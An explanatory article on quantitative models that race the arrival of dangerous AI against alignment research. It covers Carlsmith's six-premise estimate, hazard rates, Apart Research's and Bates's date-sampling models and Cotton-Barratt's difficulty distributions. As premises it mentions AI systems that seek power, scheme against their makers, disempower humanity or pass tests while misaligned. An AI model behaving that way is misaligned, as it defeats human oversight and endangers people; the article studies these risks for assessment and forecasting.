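# Formal models of the race between alignment progress and capability arrival

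## What these models ask and the ideas they share

Formal models of the race between alignment progress and capability arrival estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by comparing two dates: when AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and when researchers know how to make such AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody knows either date, so the models estimate how likely it is that enough alignment research will exist when dangerous AI arrives.

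The basic reasoning behind these models can be stated without mathematics. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that safety progress takes time, and that developers will fail if, at any stage, they don't have enough time to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay. He puts much of his hope in AI systems doing the alignment research, because human researchers are too scarce and too slow, but he adds that it still matters how much time those systems have.

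In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith gives a toy model of the problem. A single AI developer has a "capability frontier", meaning the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", meaning the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research extends the range, restraint holds the frontier back, and the developer uses risk evaluation to find out where the range ends. How hard the range is to extend depends on facts that nobody chose, such as which training methods produce systems that scheme against their makers. The toy model becomes a model of the race when numbers are assigned to how fast the range grows, how fast the frontier moves and how far the range must reach.

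### Two races with one name

The race in these models is between two bodies of knowledge, safety research and capabilities. Often the same company funds both and would be glad to see safety research finish first. In AI policy, "race" has a more familiar meaning, a competition between companies or countries to build the most powerful system first, and people often confuse the two. Those competitors each gain from finishing first, and what matters is how much caution they give up to do it.

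The race between developers and the race between alignment and capability can each happen without the other. Carlsmith's lone developer can still push its capability frontier past its safety range because it is impatient or misjudges the risk. If alignment were easy, two developers could race each other and both keep control of their systems.

In practice, though, competition between developers changes the odds that safety research succeeds in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers hurry, AI spends less time at each level of capability, so researchers make less safety progress before the next level arrives. It also argues that competition pulls people and AI labour away from safety work. The first argument holds only if safety research speeds up less than capabilities do. If faster AI progress gave safety researchers proportionally better tools, they would reach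 each level sooner but with as much work done. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case in a formal model of the game between developers, where a side that sees second place as an infinite loss removes its safeguards to move faster.

Public appeals from inside the industry now describe both the race between research and capabilities and the race between developers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warn that capabilities may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the industry to slow capability growth "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

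The remedies also differ. Hiring more alignment researchers doesn't change a rival's incentives, while an agreement between rivals does. But the agreement helps alignment research only if someone uses the extra time to do it.

### AGI, alignment, catastrophe

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do nearly all economically valuable cognitive work. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), which announced a large American grantmaker's essay competition, uses a similar definition. It describes AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do almost any task of economic or strategic value, for about what a human worker would cost or less. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoids the term and remarks that some people use it to mean "you know, the big AI thing". The choice of milestone matters in a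 race model because the weaker the system a modeller counts as dangerous, the sooner it arrives and the less time alignment research has.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, which is different from making it good at its job. In Carlsmith's example, an AI that trades shares and loses money because it guessed wrong about a price is incompetent but not misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designers wanted. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation.

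In most of these models, catastrophe means permanent loss of human control over AI. Carlsmith uses the term "existential catastrophe" for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. Under his definition, concluding that humans losing power would be a catastrophe requires a further argument, and he gives that step its own probability.

Since the dates are unknown, a modeller describes each with a probability distribution, which divides a total probability of 100% among the possible dates. The distribution for dangerous AI is called the arrival distribution. Arrival is as likely before its median date as after it. In April 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a median of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI. The median doesn't show how spread out the distribution is. Two forecasters could both give a median of 2038, but one could put the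 chance of arrival before 2030 at 5% and the other at 30%. A research programme that needs until 2030 would be six times as likely to finish too late under the second forecast.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

In some models, the danger of catastrophe lasts for as long as powerful, imperfectly aligned systems are in use, rather than being confined to the day they arrive. These models use a hazard rate, a tool from engineering studies of how long components last. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. IEEE's *Hazard Function* defines it as h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t and f(t) is the rate at which F(t) grows.

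Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of getting through the period safely is exp(−H), so the probability that the event happens is

1 − exp(−H).

If the hazard is 1% a month for a year, then H = 0.01 × 12 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11.3%. Adding the monthly hazards gives 12%, which is slightly too high because each month's hazard applies only if catastrophe hasn't already happened. The difference hardly matters over one year, but over ten years H is 1.2, and addition gives a meaningless 120% where the formula gives about 70%.

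According to *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, the median waiting time with a constant hazard λ is ln 2 / λ. At 1% a month that is about 69 months, a little under six years. A modeller can also give each month its own rate and add the rates up to get the cumulative hazard H. Suppose alignment researchers make a discovery halfway through the year that cuts the monthly hazard from 1% to 0.5%. H falls to 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, and the year's risk drops from 11.3% to 8.6%. The same discovery in the first week would have cut the risk to about 6%, so the timing of research matters as well as its content.

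### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of AI risk, Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, includes no such timing. It breaks the path to catastrophe into six premises, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. The report concerns what he calls APS systems, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power (science, strategy, hacking, persuasion), makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power over people would let it do.

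| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
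| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product of the six premises' probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without redoing the table. He asks readers to treat all the numbers as tentative. Forecasters are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he concedes that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. Catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false, so the product is a lower bound.

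The model uses a date, 2070, only as a deadline. Carlsmith notes that a later deadline would raise the overall probability, since there would be more time for things to go wrong. But no premise takes as an input how long alignment research has had. If APS systems arrived in 2065 instead of 2030, with the same deadline, researchers would have had 35 more years to work on alignment, and the multiplication would not change.

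Carlsmith does take time into account. In explaining his 40% for the third premise, he remarks in a parenthesis that 50 years is a long time in which to make progress. But the formula contains only the single figure of 40%, which can be read as an average over arrival dates. In an invented example, the premise has a probability of 60% if AI arrives early and 20% if it arrives late, and the two are equally likely. If early arrival becomes three times as likely as late, the average rises to 50%, and the final product rises from 5.1% to 6.4% even with the other five numbers unchanged (the first would surely rise too). The remark about 50 years is now dated, since the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Anyone who reuses the 2021 formula today has to correct the third premise by hand, and the formula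 doesn't show by how much.

### What a date adds, and what it costs

A dated model does that averaging in the open. It needs at least three inputs that Carlsmith's doesn't have:

- an arrival distribution for dangerous AI
- a difficulty threshold, which is the amount of accumulated research at which alignment counts as solved
- a rate of progress, which says how quickly research accumulates.

A simplified example shows how these ideas fit together. Suppose the threshold is 3,000 researcher-years of work and 300 people work on it, so they finish in ten years. If the arrival distribution gives a 30% chance of dangerous AI within ten years, there is a 30% chance that the research comes too late. Doubling the workforce shortens the work to five years, and if the chance of arrival within five years is 10%, the chance of being late falls to 10%. To get the probability of catastrophe, the modeller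 multiplies the chance of being late by the chance that an unprepared world suffers a catastrophe. The modeller can estimate that second chance with something like Carlsmith's last three premises.

The example is too simple in almost every respect. Doubling the number of people rarely halves the time, and no one knows the threshold, so it needs its own probability distribution. But the example does connect a decision, how many people to hire, to the risk. A fixed set of probabilities suits Carlsmith's report, which expressly leaves aside which interventions would lower the risk, but it suits a funder or a government much less well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI development as a roll of dice with some fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people choose to do. Modeling dates and rates of progress is one way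 to include some of those choices in the calculation.

These models also combine two questions that people usually ask separately. The Open Philanthropy contest, for example, invited essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070. If alignment is a race against time, the probability of catastrophe depends on when before 2070 AGI arrives. One contest entry therefore rebuilt Carlsmith's model to include dates.

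However, most of the new inputs are judgments, not measurements. Researchers can count the people who work on alignment and, with more difficulty, the money spent on it, but they can't measure an arrival date. Carlsmith cites a 2017 survey in which AI experts gave a median probability of more than 30%, or more than 50%, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066, depending on how the surveyors phrased the question. When they asked about the "full automation of labor" by the same year, the figure was 3% or 10%. *My AI Opinions*, a more recent essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, builds an arrival distribution by arguing for each range of years in turn, and keeps some probability for dates past 2045 in case its author is "fundamentally wrong about everything". Keeping some in reserve is sensible, but no data set determines how much.

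Carlsmith is unusually open about how uncertain such numbers are. His central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he has in mind that day. When he uses low and then high values for all six premises, the product ranges from about 1% to about 40%. A model that includes dates has this uncertainty and adds more, mainly through the difficulty threshold. Nobody has yet aligned a system far more capable than its makers, so there is no past case to use in estimating how much research it takes.

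## Models that race two uncertain dates

The simplest way to put dates into an estimate of AI risk is to choose one probability distribution for the year in which researchers solve alignment and another for the year in which AGI arrives. A computer then draws a pair of years, one from each distribution, thousands of times. The share of pairs in which alignment comes first is the estimated chance that researchers finish in time. Some versions use the date of a catastrophe instead of the date of AGI, which also gives researchers any years between AGI and the catastrophe.

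If both distributions are normal (bell curves), the modeller can skip the simulation. Write A for the alignment date and G for the AGI date, with means μ_A and μ_G and standard deviations σ_A and σ_G. As long as the two dates are jointly normal, the gap G − A is normal too, and alignment comes first whenever the gap is positive. So

P(alignment first) = Φ((μ_G − μ_A) / σ_gap), where σ_gap = √(σ_A² + σ_G² − 2ρσ_Aσ_G).

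Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The correlation ρ runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if learning one date would not change the forecast of the other.

Suppose the mean date is 2037 for alignment and 2040 for AGI, each with a standard deviation of ten years, and that the dates are uncorrelated. Then σ_gap is 14.1 years, and the chance that alignment comes first is Φ(3/14.1), or 58%. The three-year lead raises the chance only slightly above even because both dates are so uncertain. If forecasters could narrow both standard deviations to three years, the same lead would give alignment a 76% chance of coming first. With the original standard deviations, alignment would still have a 42% chance of coming first if its mean date were three years after AGI's.

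### Safety timelines

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early calculation of this kind after fourteen people met in London in the summer of 2022. The participants drew their AGI forecasts on a whiteboard, and the combined result was close to the Metaculus forecast. They then tried to forecast when alignment would be solved, but very few of them had ever thought about it. The few who offered a date ended up at 2037, then fifteen years away.

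Apart turned this into a normal distribution with a median of 2037 and a standard deviation of ten years, and sampled it against Metaculus's AGI forecast. Alignment came first in 58.73% of draws, though the decimals come from the simulation and don't reflect how precisely either date is known. Apart described the normal distribution as purely illustrative, and it puts about 7% of its probability on dates before the meeting took place.

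The second step adjusted existing estimates of catastrophe. Apart averaged the estimates of 24 people, mostly AI safety researchers, and got 28.73%. It assumed that a solution to alignment would work with 90% probability, and reduced the average according to how likely a solution was by the year AGI arrived:

adjusted risk = 28.73% × (1 − 0.9 × probability of a solution by that year).

The adjusted risk is 24.6% if AGI arrives in 2027, 15.8% if it arrives in 2037, and 7% if it arrives in 2047. But many of the people whose estimates were averaged to get 28.73% had presumably already allowed for some success in safety research, as Apart acknowledged in a footnote. To the extent that they had, the formula counts that success twice. The average was also unreliable because two researchers on the list objected that Apart had taken their figures from remarks about narrower scenarios. One offered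 90% in place of 50%, and the other about 10% in place of 30%.

Apart's result of 58.73% is hard to reconcile with the AGI forecast named in its formula, Metaculus's question on "weak" AGI, a single system that can pass a fixed set of tests. Hadshar, in a comparison of AI forecasts written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the Metaculus medians for the end of October 2022 as 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for a stronger version. With a median of 2028, AGI would come before 2028 in half the draws. Alignment would come first in at most 18% of those, which adds at most nine percentage points, so it would also have to come first in almost every draw in the other half. The result must therefore rest on a median nearer 2040, either from the stronger question or from an older forecast for the weak one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the weak forecast moved from October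 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. With a median of 2028 and a standard deviation of ten years, the two-date formula gives alignment only a 26% chance of coming first, which is a reason for worry rather than the "case for hope" that Apart drew from its calculation.

Newer forecasts lower the calculated chance that alignment comes first. In 2026 the Metaculus median was September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for the stronger version. Fitting rough bell curves to those forecasts, and leaving the alignment date at 2037, gives alignment about an 18% chance of arriving before weak AGI and a 30% chance of arriving before the stronger version. Even these figures are too high, because the old alignment curve puts about 15% of its probability on dates before mid-2026, and nobody had solved alignment by then.

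When asked about the race directly in 2024, forecasters gave a 1% chance that someone would solve the control problem before weak AGI, according to a figure displayed beside a related Metaculus question, Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* Part of the difference from 58.73% must come from what people count as a solution. Apart suggested a test in which a panel of fifteen experts would have to expect a proposed method to make advanced AI improve human life, with an average confidence above some threshold such as 85%. Another forecaster could reasonably ask for a proof, or for ten years without an accident, and would then give a much later date.

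One commenter suggested basing the date on how long past research programmes took, choosing programmes that resembled alignment in their funding and their mix of theory and application. Grants from American science and defence agencies might include some. Apart replied that it was planning something similar with mathematics problems and solar cells. Such a record would be better evidence than a whiteboard estimate, although someone would still have to decide which old problems resemble alignment.

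### When the two dates move together

Another commenter noticed that Apart had sampled the two dates independently and asked whether that assumption was very unlikely to be true. Apart agreed that the dates probably influence each other and said the calculation was only meant to show that this kind of calculation could be done.

The AGI and alignment dates could be correlated in either direction. Better AI gives alignment researchers better tools and more realistic systems to study, so an early AGI date may go with an early alignment date. But if talented people leave safety work to build more capable systems, AGI comes sooner and alignment later. The two-date formula shows how each kind of correlation changes the odds. The table uses a standard deviation of ten years for both dates.

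| Correlation (ρ) | Alignment expected 3 years before AGI | Alignment expected 9 years after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57% | 30% |
| 0 | 58% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 8% |

A positive correlation between the two dates makes the side that is already ahead more likely to finish first, because the gap between the dates varies less when both tend to be early or late together. The objection therefore does little to weaken Apart's calculation with AGI around 2040, and might even strengthen it. With AGI around 2028, assuming independence makes the outlook much too optimistic.

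A government also can't work out from a correlation what a delay would achieve, because the same value of ρ could have different causes. Alignment and AGI might tend to arrive together because researchers can only learn to align advanced systems by working on them. In that case, holding back AGI by five years might hold back alignment by nearly as much. If they arrive together because both fields recruit from the same growing pool of talent, alignment research could carry on during the delay and gain most of the five years.

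### The contest and its static entries

The most developed model of this type was an entry in the AI Worldviews Contest, for which Open Philanthropy (2023), now called Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 in six prizes. The contest followed an earlier one by the Future Fund. Two thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and one third for clarifying the concepts. The judges' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50% before they read the entries.

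The competition drew 135 submissions, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). The six winning entries were about interest rates, evolution, deceptive AI, historical base rates, imitation learning and uncertainty in forecasts, and none took the pace of alignment research as its subject. The EA Forum's public list, *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), has about twenty entries. Judging by their titles, only one, "The Race to the End of Humanity", compares a date for alignment with a date for catastrophe. Its author is Alex Bates, an economist who models health spending and posts as Froolow.

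Bates did win a third prize, but for a different essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which has no dates and which he had written for the Future Fund's competition. The rules allowed each entrant only one prize. The essay takes Carlsmith's chain of premises, assumes that someone invents AGI, and fills in the remaining probabilities from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe.

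Bates then replaced the average for each step with a randomly chosen respondent's answer, multiplied these answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. More than half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or higher. One very low answer is enough to make a product tiny, because the other answers are at most one and can't raise it. The geometric mean of the products was 1.6%, which Bates made his headline figure.

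That 1.6% is the typical product, not the chance of catastrophe. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 36%, the geometric mean is 6%, but an insurer would have to charge for the ordinary average, 18.5%. When the picks are independent, the ordinary average of the products is close to the product of the averages, so the method leaves the total risk roughly unchanged. It does give a reason to find out whether we are in a low-risk or high-risk world, and Bates recommends spending more on that question than on refining the average.

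Another entry uses a tree of scenarios to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from loss of control. It starts with a 26% chance of some AI-related catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, a figure derived from Metaculus forecasts and an outside estimate of when AGI will arrive. It divides this probability among sixteen scenarios, which differ in how intense the competition is, how fast capabilities take off, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. It then estimates how often each scenario involves loss of control and how often humanity could recover. The resulting risk is 5.7% for permanent catastrophes from loss of control and 6.0% for permanent catastrophes from other AI-related causes, such as engineered pandemics.

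The only timing variable in this tree is whether takeoff is fast or slow. With intense competition and a single dominant system, for example, the tree gives misalignment a 70% probability after a fast takeoff and 60% after a slow one, partly because a fast takeoff leaves less time for alignment. Like Carlsmith's formula and *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the tree does not account for how many years of research came before the takeoff.

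### The Race to the End of Humanity

Bates wrote his second essay to show that the structure of a model can matter as much as the numbers in it. He compares Carlsmith's model to one runner facing a row of hurdles, where the only question is whether the runner reaches the end. But if something else happens first, reaching the end no longer matters. Borrowing the idea of an uncertain alignment date from Apart, he rebuilt the model as a race between three outcomes:

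- **Out-of-control AI catastrophe.** This outcome follows Carlsmith's steps, but each step now takes time as well as having a probability.
- **Alignment.** Bates defines this as a solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero.
- **Unrelated catastrophe.** This covers permanent totalitarian rule, which could begin at any time, extinction from causes such as an asteroid or a pandemic, and the deliberate use of AI to kill or subjugate humanity.

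The dates come from Bates's 2022 survey. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked the question, and alignment in 2060. Each run of the model picks dates at random from the answers, calculates when each outcome would happen, and counts the earliest as the result. Bates fixed the probabilities of the steps at their averages so that only the dates could change the result. He also capped the arrival date of AI at 2070, to match the contest question, and made alignment impossible in runs that drew a respondent who had given no date for it.

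Adding dates to the model lowers its estimate of the chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%, a fall of about a third. Bates at one point mistakenly calls this an increase of about 30%.

The model shows a fall in risk because respondents' answers were widely spread. The medians alone would suggest no fall, since the median date for catastrophe is a few years before the median date for alignment. But about 20% of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe, as did 65% of those who thought alignment possible within a century. Only one person expected alignment before the invention of AI, so nearly all the benefit in Bates's model comes from work that researchers finish after dangerous AI exists but before it causes a catastrophe. If catastrophe followed invention within months, most of that benefit would disappear.

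### How far to trust the fall

The fall in AI risk from 9.8% to 6.7% overstates the benefit to humanity. Bates reports that nearly half of the probability that moved went to outcomes such as nuclear war and totalitarian rule, which occurred before AI could cause a catastrophe. If that means half of the 3.1 points, alignment research prevents a catastrophe in only about 1.6% of all runs. Funders who care about survival, and not only about AI, should quote this smaller number.

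The random picks cause another problem because one run can combine an optimist's early alignment date with someone else's late catastrophe date, even if neither person believes in that combination. Bates had admitted in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that this sampling method fails when the inputs are correlated. The survey puts alignment slightly behind catastrophe, and under the two-date formula a positive correlation lowers the chance that the side that is behind comes first. If people who expect one date early also tend to expect the other early, then 6.7% is probably too low. Sampling each respondent's dates as a pair would have been a simple remedy.

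The starting figure is uncertain too. Bates's first essay gives 18.7% for out-of-control catastrophe and his second gives 9.8%, though both appear to use the same survey. This gap of about nine points is nearly three times the effect of adding dates, so the proportional fall is safer to rely on than either percentage.

Even the proportion depends on who answered. The respondents were 42 volunteers from a community that worries about AI, and Bates later noticed that they had understood "alignment" in different ways. Their median date of 2060 is 23 years later than the one Apart's group produced in the same year. Replacing 2037 with 2060 in the earlier example, with AGI still in 2040 and ten-year standard deviations, lowers the chance that alignment comes first from 58% to 8%. Estimates from two small groups of interested people can therefore support nearly opposite conclusions. The arrival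 date also matters, because moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk in Bates's model.

Bates's model also assumes that alignment happens all at once and works perfectly. He regretted this assumption and suggested that people might accept a solution that reduced the danger to roughly that of nuclear war. He also tried a version in which researchers could win the race by inventing a reliable test for misalignment before anyone gave AI dangerous powers, because he expected governments to ban systems that failed the test. This version moved a good deal more probability from catastrophe to alignment, but he left it out of his main results because he didn't trust his understanding of the technical issues.

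Whether one perfect step is a reasonable simplification depends on whether developers can learn from failure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, arguing that safeguards can develop incrementally along with the models. Another researcher in the article, Garriga-Alonso, thinks alignment is much easier than expected because developers can fail many times and still recover. If they are right, alignment has no single completion date, and safety methods have to keep up with each new generation of systems. The article also mentions the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that there won't be enough time for repeated attempts before AGI. In that case, Bates's all-or-nothing date would be a better approximation.

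Forecasters don't seem to expect a clear date on which alignment is solved. On Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), the median forecast was that about 31% of the experts would consider the techniques of the time sufficient, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 16% to 52%. Only 33 people took part. Any outcome in that range would make it hard to say whether alignment had been solved by 2029.

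Apart and Bates both take the alignment date from people's guesses, and nothing in either model can change it, so even doubling the number of alignment researchers would make no difference. Bates lists this as one way his model is worse than Carlsmith's, because it treats time as what alignment needs, when the real shortage might be money or expertise.

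## The research stock and the unknown difficulty of alignment

Hiring more researchers can change the alignment date only in a model that derives the date from the amount of research done. Such a model needs a research stock, R(t), which is the safety research accumulated by time t, and a probability distribution for the difficulty threshold, D. Researchers solve alignment when R(t) reaches D, so the alignment date depends on the distribution of D and how fast R(t) grows. Today's stock is a convenient unit for R(t) and D. If D is 10, solving alignment takes a total of ten times the research done so far.

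### The chance of being unprepared

Let F_D(r) be the probability that the threshold is r or lower. The stock at time t is R(t), so the chance that researchers have solved alignment by then is F_D(R(t)), and the chance that they haven't is 1 − F_D(R(t)). The arrival date is uncertain too, so the modeller weights each possible date by its probability and adds up the results:

P(unsolved at arrival) = ∫ p(t) [1 − F_D(R(t))] dt.

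Here p(t) is the arrival distribution, so p(t) dt is the chance that dangerous AI arrives in a short interval dt around time t. The bracket is the chance that alignment is still unsolved at that time, and the integral runs from today onwards. If dangerous AI might never arrive, p(t) integrates to less than one, and the missing probability adds no risk.

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 15, and the chance of having solved alignment is 20% by the earlier date and 60% by the later one. The chance that AI arrives before alignment is solved is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%, or 60%. Extra researchers raise the research stock R(t) at both dates, which lowers both the 80% and the 40%.

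The formula treats the difficulty of alignment as independent of the arrival date, which could be wrong. If general intelligence has a simple recipe, for instance, AI might both arrive early and be easy to understand. A modeller who expects such a link can use a different F_D for each arrival date.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The hardest part is choosing F_D. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a method for one-off problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to the nearest factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. He also assumes that D units of resources solve the problem completely and that anything less doesn't solve it at all.

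He begins with someone who knows nothing about the problem and so has no reason to favour one scale of difficulty over another, which leads to a power law. Spending z units without success rules out every value of D below z. This leaves a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D exceeds r is (z/r)^α, and a smaller α means a larger chance of extreme difficulty. The distribution assumes that there is always some chance of a solution in the next minute and that the problem is certainly solvable, but neither assumption fits every problem.

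Most people know a little more than nothing. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep uncertainty is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. On a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten has the same width, a curve that passes the test can't be very narrow. Ignorance should also make it smooth, usually with a single peak. He therefore approximates the curve with a flat box that runs from x, the lowest plausible difficulty, to y, the highest. This is a log-uniform distribution, and for any stock z inside the box

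P(solved by the time the stock reaches z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Every doubling of the stock adds the same amount to the chance of success, a pattern Cotton-Barratt calls logarithmic returns. One more researcher-year adds half as much after the stock has doubled, because it is half as large a fraction of the total.

The box-shaped distribution fits badly when people know something about the difficulty, D. If part of the problem is repetitive work of known size, D can't be smaller than that part, and much of the probability may lie just above it. If a slow but reliable method exists, the probability has a spike at the amount of research that method requires.

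### A running example

Two difficulty distributions, here called WIDE and NARROW, show how much the choice of distribution matters. In both cases the stock grows 25% a year with continuous compounding, so R(t) = exp(0.25t). The number of safety researchers has been growing at roughly this rate, and Cotton-Barratt points out in a follow-up essay that total past effort grows at the same rate as annual effort once annual effort has grown exponentially for a long time.

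WIDE is log-uniform from 1 to 1,000 times today's research stock. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so each year adds 0.25/6.9, or 3.6 percentage points, to the chance of a solution. The stock reaches 1,000 times today's level after about 28 years.

**NARROW** is log-normal, so the logarithm of D follows a bell curve. The median is about 12 times today's stock (a logarithm of 2.5) and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, so D has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 4.5 and 33 times today's stock. Since the logarithm of the stock rises by 0.25 a year, the solution date also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 2.5/0.25 = 10 years from now and a standard deviation of 1/0.25 = 4 years.

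| Years from now | Stock (today = 1) | Chance of a solution, WIDE | Chance of a solution, NARROW | Gain from doubling the stock, WIDE | Gain from doubling the stock, NARROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 18% | 11% | 10 points | 18 points |
| 10 | 12 | 36% | 50% | 10 points | 26 points |
| 20 | 148 | 72% | 99% | 10 points | under 1 point |

WIDE gives better odds than NARROW for arrivals in the first seven and a half years, even though its median difficulty is 32 times today's stock and NARROW's is only 12 times. The odds for an early arrival depend on the probability that alignment turns out to be easy, which is higher under WIDE. NARROW gives much better odds for later arrivals because it assigns almost no probability to a difficulty hundreds of times today's stock.

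The value of extra research also depends on the shape. Under WIDE, doubling the stock adds ten points at all three dates. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, reached the same conclusion for AI safety in general. If returns are logarithmic and growth is exponential, the benefit of a lasting percentage boost to the field doesn't depend on when AI arrives. Under NARROW, the benefit peaks around year 9 and then almost disappears.

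NARROW also explains how the bell-curve alignment dates in the two-date models could arise. Apart Research's 2022 curve, with a mean 15 years away and a standard deviation of 10 years, would follow if the research stock grew at 25% a year and the threshold were log-normal with a median 43 times the 2022 stock. In NARROW, however, the date depends on how fast the stock grows. At 50% a year, NARROW's solution date would be 5 years away with a standard deviation of 2 years.

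Cotton-Barratt left open what a log-normal distribution would do to his results. One effect is that mistakes about difficulty matter more. He argues that a wrong guess about the top of the box matters little, because the formula uses only its logarithm. If the top of WIDE is really 10,000, the ten-year chance falls from 36% to 27%. But a tenfold increase in NARROW's median cuts the ten-year chance from 50% to 1%. WIDE is almost as sensitive to its lower end. If the box runs from 10 to 10,000, the ten-year chance is only 3%. Cotton-Barratt allows for this, and warns that the box is badly wrong for problems that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars.

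By his own 30% test, even WIDE is slightly too confident, because it puts a third of its probability on each factor of ten. NARROW is far too confident, because it puts 75% on a single factor of ten. Choosing NARROW therefore requires evidence about how hard alignment is.

There is little evidence on how much further research reduces the risk. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 calculation by an American undergraduate, assumes that each doubling of cumulative research cuts the risk by 5%, though its author admits that nobody has measured this figure. If each doubling removed 5% of today's risk, removing all of it would take 20 doublings, which corresponds to a box with its top at about a million times today's stock. WIDE assumes that each doubling removes twice as much.

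### When no amount of research is enough

Some problems have no solution. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of teleportation, which the laws of physics may forbid. Alignment might also have no solution, at least for systems far more capable than people. A modeller can account for this by assigning probability q to there being no solution and spreading the rest over finite values of D. The chance of a solution by time t is then (1 − q) F_D(R(t)).

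If q is 20%, WIDE's ten-year chance falls from 36% to 29%, and NARROW's twenty-year chance falls from 99% to 80%. The chance of being unprepared can't fall below 20%, however long AI takes to arrive.

The "never" share also changes what people should conclude from a long wait. Under the original WIDE distribution, waiting is mildly encouraging. Someone who reaches year 10 without a solution can rule out the easy values of D, and the chance of success in the following year has risen from 3.6% to about 5.7%. With a 20% share on "never", the probability that the problem is insoluble also rises, to 28% after ten years without a solution and nearly half after twenty. This assumes that people would recognise a solution if they had one, which is doubtful if a misaligned system can pass their tests.

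### From the steam engine to P versus NP

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus on how difficult alignment is, and quotes Anthropic's view that making AI safe could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew this range as a scale with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo (the American moon-landing programme), P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check, and it is still unsolved 55 years after Stephen Cook posed it. Olah drew curves over the scale to show how likely different groups think each level of difficulty is. Anthropic's curve peaks between steam engine and Apollo, with a smaller peak near impossible.

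Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, holds a view close to that curve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he places alignment in the trivial or steam-engine range if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible, because researchers have mostly not met the hard parts yet. People can still read and judge what current models do, but they won't be able to do that with systems smarter than themselves. He is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as hard as P versus NP.

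If Hubinger is right, recent successes provide little evidence about D. Cotton-Barratt notes more generally that nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one sub-question, so solving the others may barely help.

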